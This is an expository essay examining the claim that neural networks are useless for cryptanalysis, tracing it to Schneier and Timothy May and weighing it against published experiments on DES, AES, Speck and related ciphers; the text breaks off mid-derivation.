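# Why neural networks are often judged useless for cryptanalysis, and which arguments for that judgement hold

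## The judgement and the terms needed to test it

Cryptanalysis is the search for weaknesses in ciphers, signature schemes and other cryptographic algorithms. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure tunes on examples until the program's outputs become useful. Networks often learn patterns that nobody specified in advance, so people have long wondered whether one could break a cipher by learning patterns in encrypted data, and cryptographers have usually answered that it could not.

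The best-known statement of this judgement is a paragraph by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier on page 155 of *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* (1996). Schneier wrote that neural nets "aren't terribly useful for cryptanalysis", mainly because of "the shape of the solution space". Networks do best where solutions vary continuously and some are better than others, because training can then move from a poor solution to a better one. Breaking a cipher offers few chances to do this because, as Schneier put it, "You either recover the key or you don't." Schneier added in brackets that this holds if the algorithm is any good, and ended by contrasting structured settings, where there is something to learn, with the "high-entropy, seemingly random world of cryptography".

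There are two arguments for this judgement, and one can fail while the other holds. The search argument is that a searcher gets no sign that a guess at the key was nearly right. The data argument is that encrypted text looks random, so it holds no pattern to find. If a cipher's output had a faint statistical bias, visible only over a million samples, there would be something to learn, even though a key with one wrong bit still decrypted everything to garbage.

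A good cipher is roughly one on which no known method beats trying every key. The bracketed condition therefore brings the paragraph close to the truism that networks will not break ciphers that nothing else breaks. The judgement is interesting only if it is about networks in particular, for instance that they do worse than other methods on ciphers with weaknesses.

Schneier gave no references for the paragraph. In November 1995 subscribers to the Cypherpunks mailing list, a forum on cryptography and its politics, were discussing the new edition, and Young (1995), in *Re: coding and nnet's*, typed the paragraph out. In the same thread Timothy May (1995) thought it sounded almost exactly like something he had written, and recalled Schneier asking to use the point. Gillogly (1995) had saved the original, which May had posted to the newsgroup sci.crypt on 10 August 1994. In that post May compared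 the key to a "needle standing up from a flat plain", and said a hill-climbing method could wander the plain for years without finding it. So the paragraph seems to go back to a newsgroup post by a well-informed amateur, with no experiment behind it. It may still be right, but it has to be judged on its reasons alone.

May's fuller version, in his cryptography FAQ, the *Cyphernomicon*, includes a remark that Schneier's lacks: well-designed modern ciphers appear to admit no analysis based on "nonrandom" properties. If true, this claim about ciphers would count against every statistical method, including neural networks. Other subscribers took up this point. Kelsey (1995) asked whether anyone had tried the smaller task of using networks to find nonrandom properties in a cipher's components, which a conventional attack could then use. A year later a contributor restated the argument, describing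 the solution as a single spike in a vast sea, and conceded that the argument would fail if the cipher had detectable biases. The reply, in *Re: Neural Nets* (1996), was that well-known attacks already detect and exploit such biases, though a well-designed cipher should make finding them impractical.

In popular versions of the argument online, writers still appeal to continuity, saying that a codebreaker gets no signal of how close they are to the solution. They also say that a cipher such as AES (the Advanced Encryption Standard, the most widely used cipher of its kind) is so hard to tell from a random function that a network would need an enormous number of inputs and outputs to model it, which would take about as much effort as trying every key.

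The judgement has since been applied to language models, networks trained on text that can read specifications, reason in words, and write and run code. In March 2026, Mothukuri and Parizi (2026) wrote in *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* that such models fail comprehensively at attacking algorithms. They attributed this to "fundamental architectural constraints" that larger models would not remove. In June, Schneier (2026) wrote in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI* that AI has a superhuman ability to find software vulnerabilities, but that "AI isn't advancing cryptography". Eight weeks later, after Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reported new attacks by a language model on a proposed signature scheme and a weakened version of AES, Schneier (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*, called the results early but "definitely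 something to watch".

### Ciphers and what counts as breaking one

A block cipher takes a block of $b$ bits and a secret key of $\kappa$ bits and returns a block of the same size. Anyone with the key can reverse this. In AES-128, $b$ and $\kappa$ are both 128. Each key selects one permutation, or shuffle, of the $2^b$ possible blocks. Bellini, Hambitzer and colleagues (2022), in *Limitations of the Use of Neural Networks in Black Box Cryptanalysis*, give a small example. Three-bit blocks allow 8! = 40,320 shuffles, and a three-bit key can select only 8 of them. Real ciphers select a far smaller share, and their security depends on nobody being able to tell the selected shuffles from the rest.

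Designers build the shuffle by repeating a simple scrambling step, the round. If $R_{k_i}$ is the round with its own round key $k_i$, which a fixed recipe derives from the main key, then the cipher with $r$ rounds is

$$E_k = R_{k_r} \circ \cdots \circ R_{k_2} \circ R_{k_1}.$$

One round is weak because each output bit depends on only some of the input bits. After two rounds of AES-128, each output bit still depends on just 32 of the 128 input bits, and the standard prescribes ten rounds. Cryptanalysts therefore study versions of a cipher with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin the full cipher has. The difficulty rises unevenly as rounds are added. In *CryptanalysisBench*, a set of cryptanalysis tasks for language models, Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026) estimate that the best known attacks on AES take about $2^{16}$ steps for five rounds, $2^{40}$ for six and $2^{100}$ for seven.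 An attack on a few rounds can thus be real cryptanalysis without coming close to threatening the full cipher.

Attackers know the algorithm and lack only the key. In a known-plaintext attack, they also have some messages (plaintexts) and their encrypted forms (ciphertexts). In a chosen-plaintext attack, they pick the messages and get them back encrypted under the unknown key. This gives them more power, because they can choose inputs that expose a weakness. If nothing better works, they can use brute force and try all $2^\kappa$ keys, where $\kappa$ is the key length in bits. Just before his paragraph on neural networks, Schneier calculated that 200 million computers, each testing a million keys a second, would need a million times the age of the universe to try every 128-bit key.

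The popular argument that imitating a cipher takes as much work as trying every key assumes that the cipher has no usable structure, which is the point in dispute. Under that assumption, a network imitating the cipher under one key would in effect have to memorise a table of all $2^b$ blocks. For AES-128 the table has $2^{128}$ entries, which equals the number of keys, but the two numbers can differ for other ciphers. Speck32/64, a small cipher from the US National Security Agency that researchers often use for experiments, has 32-bit blocks and 64-bit keys. Its table has $2^{32}$ entries, but it has $2^{64}$ possible keys, about four billion times as many.

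"Breaking" a cipher can mean several things. The easiest goal is distinguishing, which means telling the cipher's output from random bits better than chance. Emulation, which means predicting the output on new inputs without finding the key, is harder, and key recovery is the hardest. Bellini, Hambitzer and Rossi (2022) point out in *A Survey on Machine Learning Applied to Symmetric Cryptanalysis* that an attacker who achieves a harder goal can also achieve the easier ones. An attacker with the key can emulate the cipher by running it, and anyone who can emulate it can distinguish its output by checking whether it matches their predictions more often than chance. The reverse is not true in general, because a distinguisher may reveal only a slight bias. Conventional attacks do, however, often use distinguishers to help recover a key.

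Theorists measure a distinguisher $D$ by its advantage. Give $D$ either a keyed function $F_k$ with a random secret key or a function $f$ drawn at random from all functions with the same inputs and outputs, let it ask for values at inputs of its choice, and have it answer 1 or 0. Then

$$\mathrm{Adv}(D) = \left|\Pr[D^{F_k}=1] - \Pr[D^{f}=1]\right|.$$

The family $F$ is a pseudorandom function if every efficient $D$ has a negligible advantage, where "efficient" means a running time that grows at most polynomially with the length of the key. (A block cipher should be compared with a random permutation instead, but distinguishing a random permutation from a random function takes about $2^{b/2}$ queries.) Nobody has proved that AES meets a standard of this kind. Cryptographers believe that it does because decades of attempts have failed to find a usable way to distinguish it from a random permutation.

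### How a network learns

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up along with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function to the next layer. A 1989 theorem shows that a network with one sufficiently large hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Much of the dispute over cryptanalysis is about whether training can find such weights.

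Take a network whose job is to predict one bit of ciphertext, $y$, from the plaintext $x$. Write $h(\theta, x)$ for its output when its weights are $\theta$. The loss measures how wrong it is on $n$ examples, for instance by the average squared error:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(h(\theta,x_i)-y_i\bigr)^2.$$

If the bit is 0 or 1 equally often and the network has found no pattern, its best policy is to answer ½ every time, for a loss of ¼. It may get below ¼ on the training examples by memorising them, so what counts is the loss on examples it has not seen. Gradient descent tries to bring the loss down by many small steps:

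$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_{t-1}).$$

The gradient $\nabla L$ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step in the opposite direction. In practice, each step uses a batch of examples, and training goes through the data many times. Shafran, Malach and colleagues (2024) point out in *Is ML-Based Cryptanalysis Inherently Limited?* that this restricts training to using the data only through gradients averaged over many samples, whereas a conventional attack can examine any single plaintext and ciphertext in detail.

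Gradient descent moves downhill on a landscape that gives the loss for every setting of a network's weights. May's plain with a needle on it is a landscape over keys. Since the weights are not key bits, the two landscapes need not have the same shape.

Long before the Cypherpunks thread, Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA, called cryptanalysis and machine learning "sister fields" in *Cryptography and Machine Learning*, an invited talk at Asiacrypt 1991. The unknown key corresponds to the unknown function that a learner must identify, and a known-plaintext attack corresponds to learning from random examples. Rivest also noted that learners often accept an approximation, while the functions used in cryptography normally don't have good approximations. He did not dismiss neural networks, observing that gradient descent had worked on some discrete learning problems and might perhaps do so in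 cryptanalysis.

### Four jobs for a network

Most statements of the judgement are about using networks to imitate a cipher. The researcher treats the cipher as a black box, collects input-output pairs under one key and trains a network to produce the right output for a new input. Xiao, Hao and Yao (2019), in *Neural Cryptanalysis*, proposed this as a way to grade ciphers whose inner workings are unknown, on the theory that a stronger cipher is harder to mimic. Their networks could mimic at most two rounds of DES, the American standard before AES. A related method trains a network on data from many keys to output the key itself. Neither method uses what cryptographers know about the cipher's design.

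A network can also serve as a statistical test inside a conventional attack, much as Kelsey had suggested. Aron Gohr did this in 2019 with shortened versions of Speck32/64. The network classified pairs of ciphertexts by whether their plaintexts differed in a particular way or were unrelated. It did not have to reproduce a ciphertext or identify a key, and conventional cryptanalysis handled the rest of the attack. According to *SoK: 5 Years of Neural Differential Cryptanalysis*, a review of the work that followed, Gohr's result "challenged conventional belief". In their survey, Bellini and colleagues found black-box methods unsuitable for real modern ciphers, but found work that combines networks with conventional cryptanalysis promising on shortened ones.

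Recovering a secret from training data is a separate task. Its main target is learning with errors (LWE), the problem of finding a secret vector from noisy linear equations modulo a number. Much of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers relies on this problem being hard. Each sample has the form $y = x \cdot s + e \bmod q$, with the same secret $s$ and a fresh small error $e$. Researchers train a network to predict $y$ from $x$, then use the trained network to work out $s$. They might recover $s$ even if the network predicts $y$ rather poorly.

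The last job is to reason about a design. In Fluri and colleagues' set-up, a language model reads a scheme's source code and documentation, looks for a flaw and writes an attack program. A separate controller holds the secrets and answers only the queries that the rules permit, and the attack counts if the program succeeds again on fresh random values. Nobody trains the model on the cipher's output, so arguments about what gradient descent can extract from ciphertext do not apply directly. The evidence that Mothukuri and Parizi cite for a fundamental limit comes mostly from other tasks, such as decrypting given texts and doing arithmetic. A human cryptanalyst would also do badly at decrypting AES in their head, so poor results on decryption tests do not show that a model cannot reason about a design.

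The dispute does not cover side-channel analysis, where a network analyses physical traces, such as a chip's power use while it computes with the key. Even Mothukuri and Parizi, who firmly judge against language models, report that networks do this better than classical statistics.

### The claims to test

Five separate claims support the judgement. They do not stand or fall together, and few of them bear on all four jobs.

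1. There is nothing to learn. A good cipher's output looks random, so training has no pattern to find. This is the end of Schneier's paragraph, and the definition of a pseudorandom function makes it precise.

2. A wrong key earns no partial credit. A guess that is right in 127 of 128 bits decrypts no better than a wild one, so a search that relies on gradual improvement has nothing to go by. This is May's needle.

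3. Ciphers are discrete and gradient descent needs smoothness. The numbers 1.0 and 1.5 are close together for a network, while to a cipher they are either different symbols or meaningless. Abadi and Andersen (2016), in *Learning to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography*, observed that classical cryptographic functions are generally not differentiable, which puts them "at odds with" training by gradient descent. They also recalled that the simplest networks cannot compute XOR, the operation that outputs 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1 and that ciphers use constantly. Their own, larger networks nevertheless learned to encrypt messages to each other.

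4. Theorems rule it out. Some concern gradient descent and its trouble with particular functions. Others come from cryptography and apply to any efficient learner, whatever its method. Rivest had already described results by Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant of this sort: an efficient way to learn even fairly simple classes of functions would break problems that cryptographers assume to be hard, such as inverting RSA. How much any of this proves about a given cipher depends on the assumptions.

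5. Networks have a record of failure. In *Limitations*, Bellini and colleagues counted numerous attempts to distinguish, emulate or recover keys with networks and found none that had outperformed conventional attacks. They were explicit that they meant black-box attempts only, and left out every technique that draws on knowledge of a cipher's internal structure.

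## The claim that a cipher's output leaves nothing to learn

People who say that a good cipher leaves a network nothing to learn usually appeal to randomness and stop there. Bellini and colleagues spelled the argument out, because they wanted to explain why black-box attacks with networks keep failing. Under a fixed key, each bit of the ciphertext is a Boolean function of the plaintext, meaning a rule that takes $m$ bits and returns one. One can write the rule as a table with $2^m$ rows, or as a polynomial whose arithmetic is modulo 2:

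$$f(x_1,\dots,x_m)=\sum_{v\in\{0,1\}^m} c_v\,x_1^{v_1}\cdots x_m^{v_m} \pmod 2.$$

There are $2^m$ coefficients $c_v$, each 0 or 1. Drawing a Boolean function at random amounts to tossing a coin for every row of the table.

Suppose someone has seen $t$ rows of a random table. Of the $2^{2^m-t}$ functions that agree with those rows, exactly half give 1 on any given unseen row, so any prediction for that row is right with probability ½, however large $t$ is. Bellini and colleagues hold that the output bits of a secure cipher should look like entries in such a table. They conclude that if every output bit depends on all $n$ input bits, a network needs on the order of $2^n$ examples, in effect the whole table, to imitate the cipher.

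They state the main step as a conjecture about multilayer perceptrons, the simplest kind of network, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. They conjecture that such a network, if trained on fewer than $2^m$ rows, will do no better than guessing on new inputs. As worded, the conjecture covers Boolean functions in general and is too strong, since their own experiments include functions that a network learned from part of the table. For random functions, the halving argument proves the claim, on average over all functions, and the proof applies to any method of prediction, including conventional statistics and calculation by hand. So if ciphers were random functions, every method would fail to imitate them, not only neural networks.

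### Input bits that do not matter

In a shortened cipher, a given output bit may depend on only $m$ of the $n$ input bits, so the table effectively has $2^m$ rows instead of $2^n$. A black-box attacker doesn't know which bits matter and has to feed the network all $n$. Bellini and colleagues call the irrelevant ones noisy bits, and ran several experiments to see how much harm they do.

One experiment used random functions of seven bits and varied how many of the seven affected the output. When all seven did, accuracy on unseen inputs never reached 100%. When only three did, the network reached 100% after about 35 examples, and with six it needed about 113 of the 128 possible inputs. Three bits have only 8 combinations and six have 64, so the network needed noticeably more examples than there are combinations of the relevant bits. Another experiment added up to 13 irrelevant bits to functions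 of eight bits. Accuracy fell as the number of irrelevant bits grew, and it fell further when those bits took random values than when they stayed at zero.

They then measured how the amount of data grows, using three irrelevant bits for every relevant one. Two-round AES-128 has the same proportion, with 32 relevant bits out of 128.

| Relevant bits | All input bits | Examples for 100% accuracy, one pass over the data | Examples for 95%, one pass | Examples for 90%, many passes |
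|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 25,650 | 24,883 | 195 |
| 6 | 24 | 52,652 | 36,153 | 1,663 |
| 8 | 32 | 194,385 | 103,932 | 9,927 |
| 10 | 40 | 2,097,056 | 952,149 | 424,209 |

They estimated from the one-pass results that perfect accuracy would take about $2^{2.1m}$ examples and 95% accuracy about $2^{2m}$. For two rounds of AES-128, where $m = 32$, that is about $2^{67}$ and $2^{64}$ examples, far more than anyone could train on.

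The estimate is rough because it extrapolates from four points, the last at ten relevant bits, to 32. In the one-pass runs, the exponent divided by $m$ was still falling at the last point. The experiments also used random functions, whereas two-round AES has a good deal of structure because it is built from eight-bit lookup tables and XORs.

Bellini and colleagues tested the rule on a smaller cipher. They shrank AES to three-bit words, which gives 48-bit blocks. After two rounds, each output bit depends on 12 input bits, and the rule predicts that $2^{24}$ examples, about 17 million, should be enough. They trained a network on that many to predict a single output bit, and after ten passes over the data it was right on 99.6% of new inputs. Training took half an hour on a server with eight graphics processors.

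This is real generalisation, because the training set held only about one in 17 million of the possible blocks. But with 12 relevant bits, the network had only 4,096 cases to tell apart, and each appeared about 4,096 times in the data. It had to find the right 12 bits out of 48 and learn the correct output for each case.

Conventional cryptanalysts, who use the cipher's design, need only about $2^{16}$ steps to attack five rounds of real AES. Most of the difficulty implied by the estimate of $2^{64}$ examples for two rounds comes from not using the design.

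### What a short key changes

For the full cipher, the argument applies a claim about random functions to a function that only looks random. Specifying a random function from 128 bits to one bit takes $2^{128}$ coin tosses, but specifying AES-128 takes only 128, because the published algorithm and the key determine every output bit for every input. An attacker who knows the algorithm therefore has $2^{128}$ candidates to choose between, rather than the $2^{2^{128}}$ that the argument assumes.

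One can work out how much data it takes to single out the right candidate. Treat a wrong key as if it produced random output. It then turns a known plaintext block into the known ciphertext block with probability $2^{-128}$, and it passes the same test on $t$ blocks with probability $2^{-128t}$. The expected number of wrong keys that fit all $t$ blocks is about

$$2^{128}\cdot 2^{-128t}=2^{128(1-t)}.$$

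With one known block, this comes to about one wrong key, and with two it is $2^{-128}$, which is practically none. So 32 bytes of known plaintext and its encryption almost certainly determine the key, and therefore the output for every other input. For Speck32/64, whose keys are longer than its blocks, the count is $2^{64}\cdot 2^{-32t}$. That leaves about four billion wrong keys after one block, about one after two, and almost none after three.

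Bellini and colleagues nearly make this point in an appendix. They take a two-bit cipher that sends 00 to 00, 01 to 11 and 10 to 01, and ask where it sends 11. All four outputs are equally good answers if the cipher can be any function, but the answer must be 10 if it is a permutation. They note that a cipher's keys narrow the choice further, but they don't use this in their main argument, and they say they know of no way to build even the permutation property into a network.

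The data therefore contains plenty of information about the key, but the obvious way to use it is to try up to $2^{128}$ keys, which is too much computation. "Looks random" must mean random to any feasible computation, as in the definition of a pseudorandom function. If AES meets that definition, no efficient training procedure can predict its output noticeably better than chance, because a model that did so could be used to distinguish AES from a random function.

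The claim therefore still holds for full AES, but it now rests on the belief that AES is strong. It applies equally to every efficient method, and it fails for any cipher that is not strong. Mothukuri and Parizi write that cryptographic engineering has "eliminated the statistical patterns" that networks exploit in simpler ciphers. This is true of patterns that someone could find with a feasible amount of computation, but the data still contain other patterns.

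Even if an output bit depends on every input bit, learning the function doesn't necessarily require a full table. The XOR of all 128 input bits depends on every one of them, but anyone who knows that the function is an XOR of some of its inputs can work out which ones from 128 well-chosen examples.

In another appendix, Bellini and colleagues describe training networks on functions of ten bits, grouped by algebraic degree, which is the largest number of variables multiplied together in any term of the polynomial. A function of degree one is an XOR of some of the inputs, possibly with the answer flipped, and 11 suitable rows of its truth table determine it completely. Yet Bellini and colleagues report needing all 1,024 rows, and training went much the same way for every degree from one to nine, with a slight irregularity for the linear functions. They raised the numbers of neurons, examples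 and training passes together, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of data. It does suggest that networks can fail on functions that are about as far from random as possible.

### Computing a cipher and learning to compute it

Networks might also fail because no network of reasonable size can compute a cipher. A general bound that Bellini and colleagues cite does not rule this out. Under that bound, a network with one hidden layer can represent any Boolean function of $m$ bits with on the order of $2^m/m^2$ neurons, which is $2^{114}$ for 128 bits.

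For AES the worry turns out to be empty. Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Neural Cryptography*, wrote the whole of AES-128 as a standard network, choosing the weights by hand. Its units use the common activation function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. With such units, XOR takes two neurons:

$$\mathrm{XOR}(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1).$$

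The harder part is the S-box, the lookup table that AES uses to replace one byte with another. A single neuron can output 1 for one chosen input and 0 for all the others. On three bits, for example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2+x_3-1)$ is 1 only at the input 101. Each output bit of the S-box equals 1 for exactly 128 of the 256 possible bytes, so the sum of 128 such neurons reproduces it, and 1,024 neurons reproduce all eight bits. AES-128 applies the S-box 16 times in each of its ten rounds, so the S-boxes in the main part of the cipher need about 164,000 neurons.

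That is small by current standards, and the network is fast. In the benchmarks that accompany the code for *Deep Neural Cryptography*, it encrypts more than two million blocks a second. A version with added protection against malformed inputs takes 11 milliseconds for 10,000 blocks, while one run of GPT-2 Large, a language model from 2019, takes 539 milliseconds. The International Association for Cryptologic Research, which runs the conference where the work appeared, reproduced the results.

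Similar constructions exist for other cryptographic functions and other kinds of network. *Exploring the Cryptographic Limits of Transformer Networks* (2026) translates several hash constructions, including the Keccak functions, into circuits and then into transformers, the architecture behind language models. The results give sizes at which a transformer could compute these functions, but they do not provide a way to train one to do so.

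According to the slides of a talk about the AES network by Shamir, Gerault and colleagues, people have trained networks on plaintext-ciphertext pairs many times, and for AES this "always failed". The networks easily memorised the examples but could not extend the mapping to new inputs. The explanation in the slides is that a good cipher destroys all the simple patterns in the training data.

That explanation fits the count of keys well enough, provided it keeps the word "simple". A network that computes AES under the unknown key exists. Anyone with the key could write it down, and two known blocks are enough to identify it, but gradient descent on raw plaintext-ciphertext pairs has not found it.

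Training works for one small piece of AES. In *Enhancing Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks for Security-Critical Applications* (2019), the networks learn a single S-box combined with one fixed key byte, and the experimenters kept only those that made no mistakes on the training data. But a byte has only 256 values, so the training set can hold the entire table, which leaves no new inputs to generalise to.

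### The record of direct imitation

Most published successes at imitating a cipher, or at recovering its key from raw data, depend on a small table or a restricted key.

Each round of DES changes only half of the block and moves the other half across unchanged. A network that learns only which bits to copy, and guesses the rest, therefore gets 75% of the bits right after one round. In the experiments for *Neural Cryptanalysis*, two of the three networks stopped at exactly that level. The third, with one wide hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, reached 99.7% after training on $2^{16}$ pairs. Bellini and colleagues explain that even the bits the round changes depend on at most seven input bits each.

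After two rounds, half of the output bits still depend on about seven input bits, while the other half depend on up to 43. Bellini and colleagues estimate that a network could learn the easy half perfectly from about $2^{12}$ chosen inputs and guess the hard half, scoring 75% overall. Xiao and colleagues got about 60%, so their network probably had not fully learned even the easy half. On three rounds, its score stayed at 50%.

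They did better with Hitag2, a cipher used in car keys for keyless entry, which outputs one bit at a time. Their network predicted the output bit with 66% accuracy after $2^{16}$ examples and 98% after $2^{20}$. Bellini and colleagues found the set-up unclear, but as they read it, the bit depends on only 15 bits of the input. Fifteen bits have 32,768 combinations, so each would appear about twice in the smaller training set and about 32 times in the larger one, and one would expect accuracy to jump. Hitag2 was already weak, with a 48-bit key, and several groups had broken it by other means.

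In 2012, Mohammed Alani reported that neural networks could decrypt full DES after training on about $2^{11}$ plaintext-ciphertext pairs, and Triple-DES after about $2^{12}$. Training took 51 and 72 minutes on average, on one ordinary computer. If this had been right, a few thousand known blocks would have been enough to break a cipher that banks relied on. Xiao and colleagues tried the same kind of network and could not reproduce the result. They also thought that Alani's networks had too few parameters for the task. Bellini and colleagues note that Alani supplied no source code, and they think the results are unlikely to be reproducible. *Investigating Deep Learning Approaches on the Security Analysis of Cryptographic Algorithms* (Chong and Salam, 2021) still listed the claim among the successes.

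#### Keys made of text

In 2020 Jaewoo So's *Deep Learning-Based Cryptanalysis of Lightweight Block Ciphers* reported breaking full-round Speck32/64 and its sister cipher Simon32/64. The abstract states the condition that every key consists of characters from a set of 64. So's networks took a plaintext and its ciphertext as input and predicted the key bits.

A key of eight such characters has $2^{48}$ possible values instead of $2^{64}$, so the restriction alone makes a brute-force search about 65,000 times smaller. It also makes some key bits easy to guess. In the usual encoding of text, the first bit of every character is 0. With this character set, the second is 1 about 83% of the time. A network can get well over 50% of the key bits right by giving the most common value for each position and ignoring the ciphertext.

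Chong and Salam's experiments suggest this is what happens. They applied So's method to Simeck32/64, whose design resembles that of Simon and Speck, and to Katan32, which works quite differently and has 254 rounds. Their best networks predicted 63.69% of the key bits for Simeck and 63.70% for Katan. Making the layers four times as wide did not change the accuracy. If the networks were learning something about the ciphers, their accuracy would probably differ between two unrelated designs.

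Chong and Salam found that for most positions the accuracy was slightly above the figure they had calculated from the bias, and in places they treat this as recovered information about the key. But a cipher that leaked its key should also leak the last bit of each character, and the networks did no better than chance on that bit. It is 0 or 1 about equally often, so the bias doesn't help predict it. Chong and Salam also estimate how many pairs an attacker would need to settle a key bit by majority vote over the network's answers. Voting helps only if the errors are independent, and a network whose output doesn't depend on the ciphertext gives the same answer every time. In their conclusion, they say that the network seems to learn only how often each bit occurs in text.

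#### Toy ciphers and repeated inputs

Chong and Salam had some success with random keys on S-DES, a teaching version of DES with 8-bit blocks and 10-bit keys. Given one plaintext and its ciphertext, their best network identified the right key out of 1,024 in 21.6% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. There are 262,144 combinations of plaintext and key but only 65,536 possible pairs of plaintext and ciphertext, so a method that picks one key per pair can be right at most a quarter of the time. The network had 160,000 training examples, more than twice the number of possible pairs, so it could approach that limit by memorising.

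*Comprehensive Neural Cryptanalysis on Block Ciphers Using Different Encryption Methods* (2024) covers DES, AES-128, Speck32/64 and toy versions of DES and AES with 16-bit blocks. According to the abstract, block ciphers can be vulnerable to imitation when there is a lot of training data. For a 16-bit block, though, 65,536 distinct examples make up the cipher's whole table under a given key. The abstract also reports perfect key recovery when the key is identical to the plaintext, but the plaintext is part of the network's input in that task, so the network only has to copy it.

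Some successes come instead from how people use a cipher on long messages. In the simplest mode, electronic codebook, the user encrypts each block separately under the same key, so equal blocks of plaintext give equal blocks of ciphertext. Bellini and colleagues review several attempts to classify encrypted data without the key. The classifiers did well in this mode but mostly failed in cipher block chaining, where each block also depends on the one before. De Mello and Xexéo reported in 2018 that they could identify the algorithm slightly more often than chance even with chaining, which Bellini and colleagues call that work's most surprising result.

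Recent tests on full-strength algorithms show the same division. *Empirical Ciphertext Distinguishability Testing of KEMs and Hybrid Encryption via Deep Learning* (2026) describes networks trained to tell encryptions of an all-zero message from encryptions of random ones. Their accuracy stayed near 50% on the post-quantum schemes ML-KEM and HQC but was perfect on plain RSA. The RSA result is expected, because RSA without added randomness always encrypts the same message in the same way.

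The networks found a pattern in AES's output only when the experimenters misused the cipher. Its common modes require a fresh counter or starting value for each message. When these values were reused, the zero messages repeatedly produced the same small set of ciphertexts, and the best networks reached 99.9%. A standard statistical test on the bytes of single ciphertexts missed this repetition, so the networks were useful for detecting the misuse.

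Older ciphers fit the pattern too. *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports that transformers can work out a letter-substitution cipher from a few examples, without training on that key. In such a cipher, each ciphertext letter depends on a single plaintext letter. The transformers did worse on the Vigenère cipher, in which the substitution also changes with the position in the text.

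#### Failures where there was something to learn

The claim explains the failures on weak ciphers less well. Even the output of full sixteen-round DES contains usable patterns. Xiao and colleagues cite a conventional attack that takes about $2^{37}$ encryptions, against $2^{56}$ for trying every key. Three-round DES is much weaker, yet their network learned nothing from it, even with $2^{20}$ training pairs.

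Chong and Salam got a similar result with Speck32/64, which has 22 rounds. They fixed a few keys, encrypted random plaintexts, and tested whether a network could tell which key had produced a given plaintext-ciphertext pair. With one round, it picked the right key out of two or four every time. With two rounds, its accuracy reached 99.5% for two keys but was no better than chance for four. With three rounds, its best accuracy for two keys was 50.24%. Someone who knew the algorithm and both keys could identify the right one by encrypting the plaintext under each, and conventional attacks had already reached eleven rounds.

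Both groups trained small networks on a laptop, and Xiao and colleagues expected larger ones to do better, so the results do not show the limits of neural networks in general. But the output of three rounds of DES or Speck is far from pseudorandom, so randomness cannot explain why these networks failed.

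## The claim that a wrong key earns no partial credit

The data from three rounds of DES or Speck had structure, so something else must explain why the networks learned nothing from it. Schneier's main argument, May's needle, might explain it. If a key with 127 of its 128 bits right decrypts no better than a random one, a network has no signal for improving its guess gradually.

If each correct bit of an AES-128 key earned credit on its own, a searcher could start from any key, flip the bits one at a time, keep the flips that helped, and finish after 128 trials. Without partial credit, the searcher has to get all 128 bits right at once, which takes about $2^{127}$ trials on average. This argument applies to any method that works by gradual improvement, not only to neural networks.

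### What one wrong key bit does

Cipher designers deliberately remove partial credit by aiming for the avalanche property, in which flipping any single bit of the plaintext or key flips each output bit with a probability of about one half. In AES, a flipped bit that enters an S-box changes about half of its eight output bits. A mixing step then spreads the change over four bytes, and the next round spreads it over all sixteen. A flipped key bit also affects the output through later rounds, because the key schedule carries the change into their round keys.

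Suppose an attacker has one plaintext block with its ciphertext, and decrypts the ciphertext using a key with one wrong bit. Under the avalanche property, each of the 128 resulting bits matches the true plaintext about as often as a coin toss would. The number of matching bits, $M$, then has

$$\mathrm{E}[M]=128\cdot\tfrac12=64,\qquad \mathrm{sd}(M)=\sqrt{128\cdot\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12}\approx 5.7.$$

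An unrelated key gives the same two figures.

With a letter-substitution cipher, by contrast, a wrong key can earn partial credit. The key is a shuffled alphabet that shows which letter replaces which. If an attacker has the right key except that E and T are swapped, only those two letters come out wrong. E makes up about 12.7% of English text and T about 9.1%, so roughly 78% of the letters are still correct, and a reader could guess the rest. A random key gets one of the 26 letters right on average, which makes about 4% of the text correct.

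| Key that the attacker tries | Substitution cipher, letters right | AES-128, bits right in one block |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 128 |
| Nearly correct | 78% with E and T swapped, over 98% with Q and Z swapped | about 64 |
| Unrelated | about 4% | about 64 |

Scores for wrong AES keys still vary by chance. Among a million wrong keys, the best should match about 91 bits of a given block. This isn't progress towards the right key, since the same wrong key would match only about 64 bits of the next block. A searcher who knew that a key had exactly one wrong bit could find the right key by flipping each of the 128 bits in turn, but the decrypted block doesn't show that a key is this close.

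The calculation scores a key by the number of matching bits in the whole block, but an attacker may choose another score. Full DES also has the avalanche property, yet in the 1990s Mitsuru Matsui's linear cryptanalysis used a faint statistical bias to test a few of the cipher's key bits separately from the rest. The needle argument therefore requires the stronger premise that no feasible score favours a nearly or partly correct key. Avalanche is evidence for that premise but doesn't prove it.

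### Keys and weights

The claim that a wrong key earns no partial credit is about how a score varies across keys, whereas training depends on how the loss varies across network weights. People who repeat the argument often confuse the two. When a network learns to imitate a cipher, all of its data come from the true key, and no wrong keys are tried. The network can earn partial credit because getting 60% of the output bits right gives a lower loss than getting 50%. Whether training can reach 60% depends on the cipher and the network, and one cannot simply infer it from the scores of different keys.

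The two surfaces do coincide if the weights are the key. Suppose someone writes the cipher out as a network, as Gerault and colleagues did for AES, and leaves only the 128 key bits adjustable. Gradient descent needs quantities that vary smoothly, so replace each key bit by a probability. Let $p_i$ be the probability of drawing the correct value for bit $i$, and let the loss be the average over keys drawn in this way. If the correct key has loss 0 and every wrong key has the same loss $c$, then

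$$L(p)=c\Bigl(1-\prod_{i=1}^{128}p_i\Bigr).$$

With every $p_i$ at ½, the slope in each direction is

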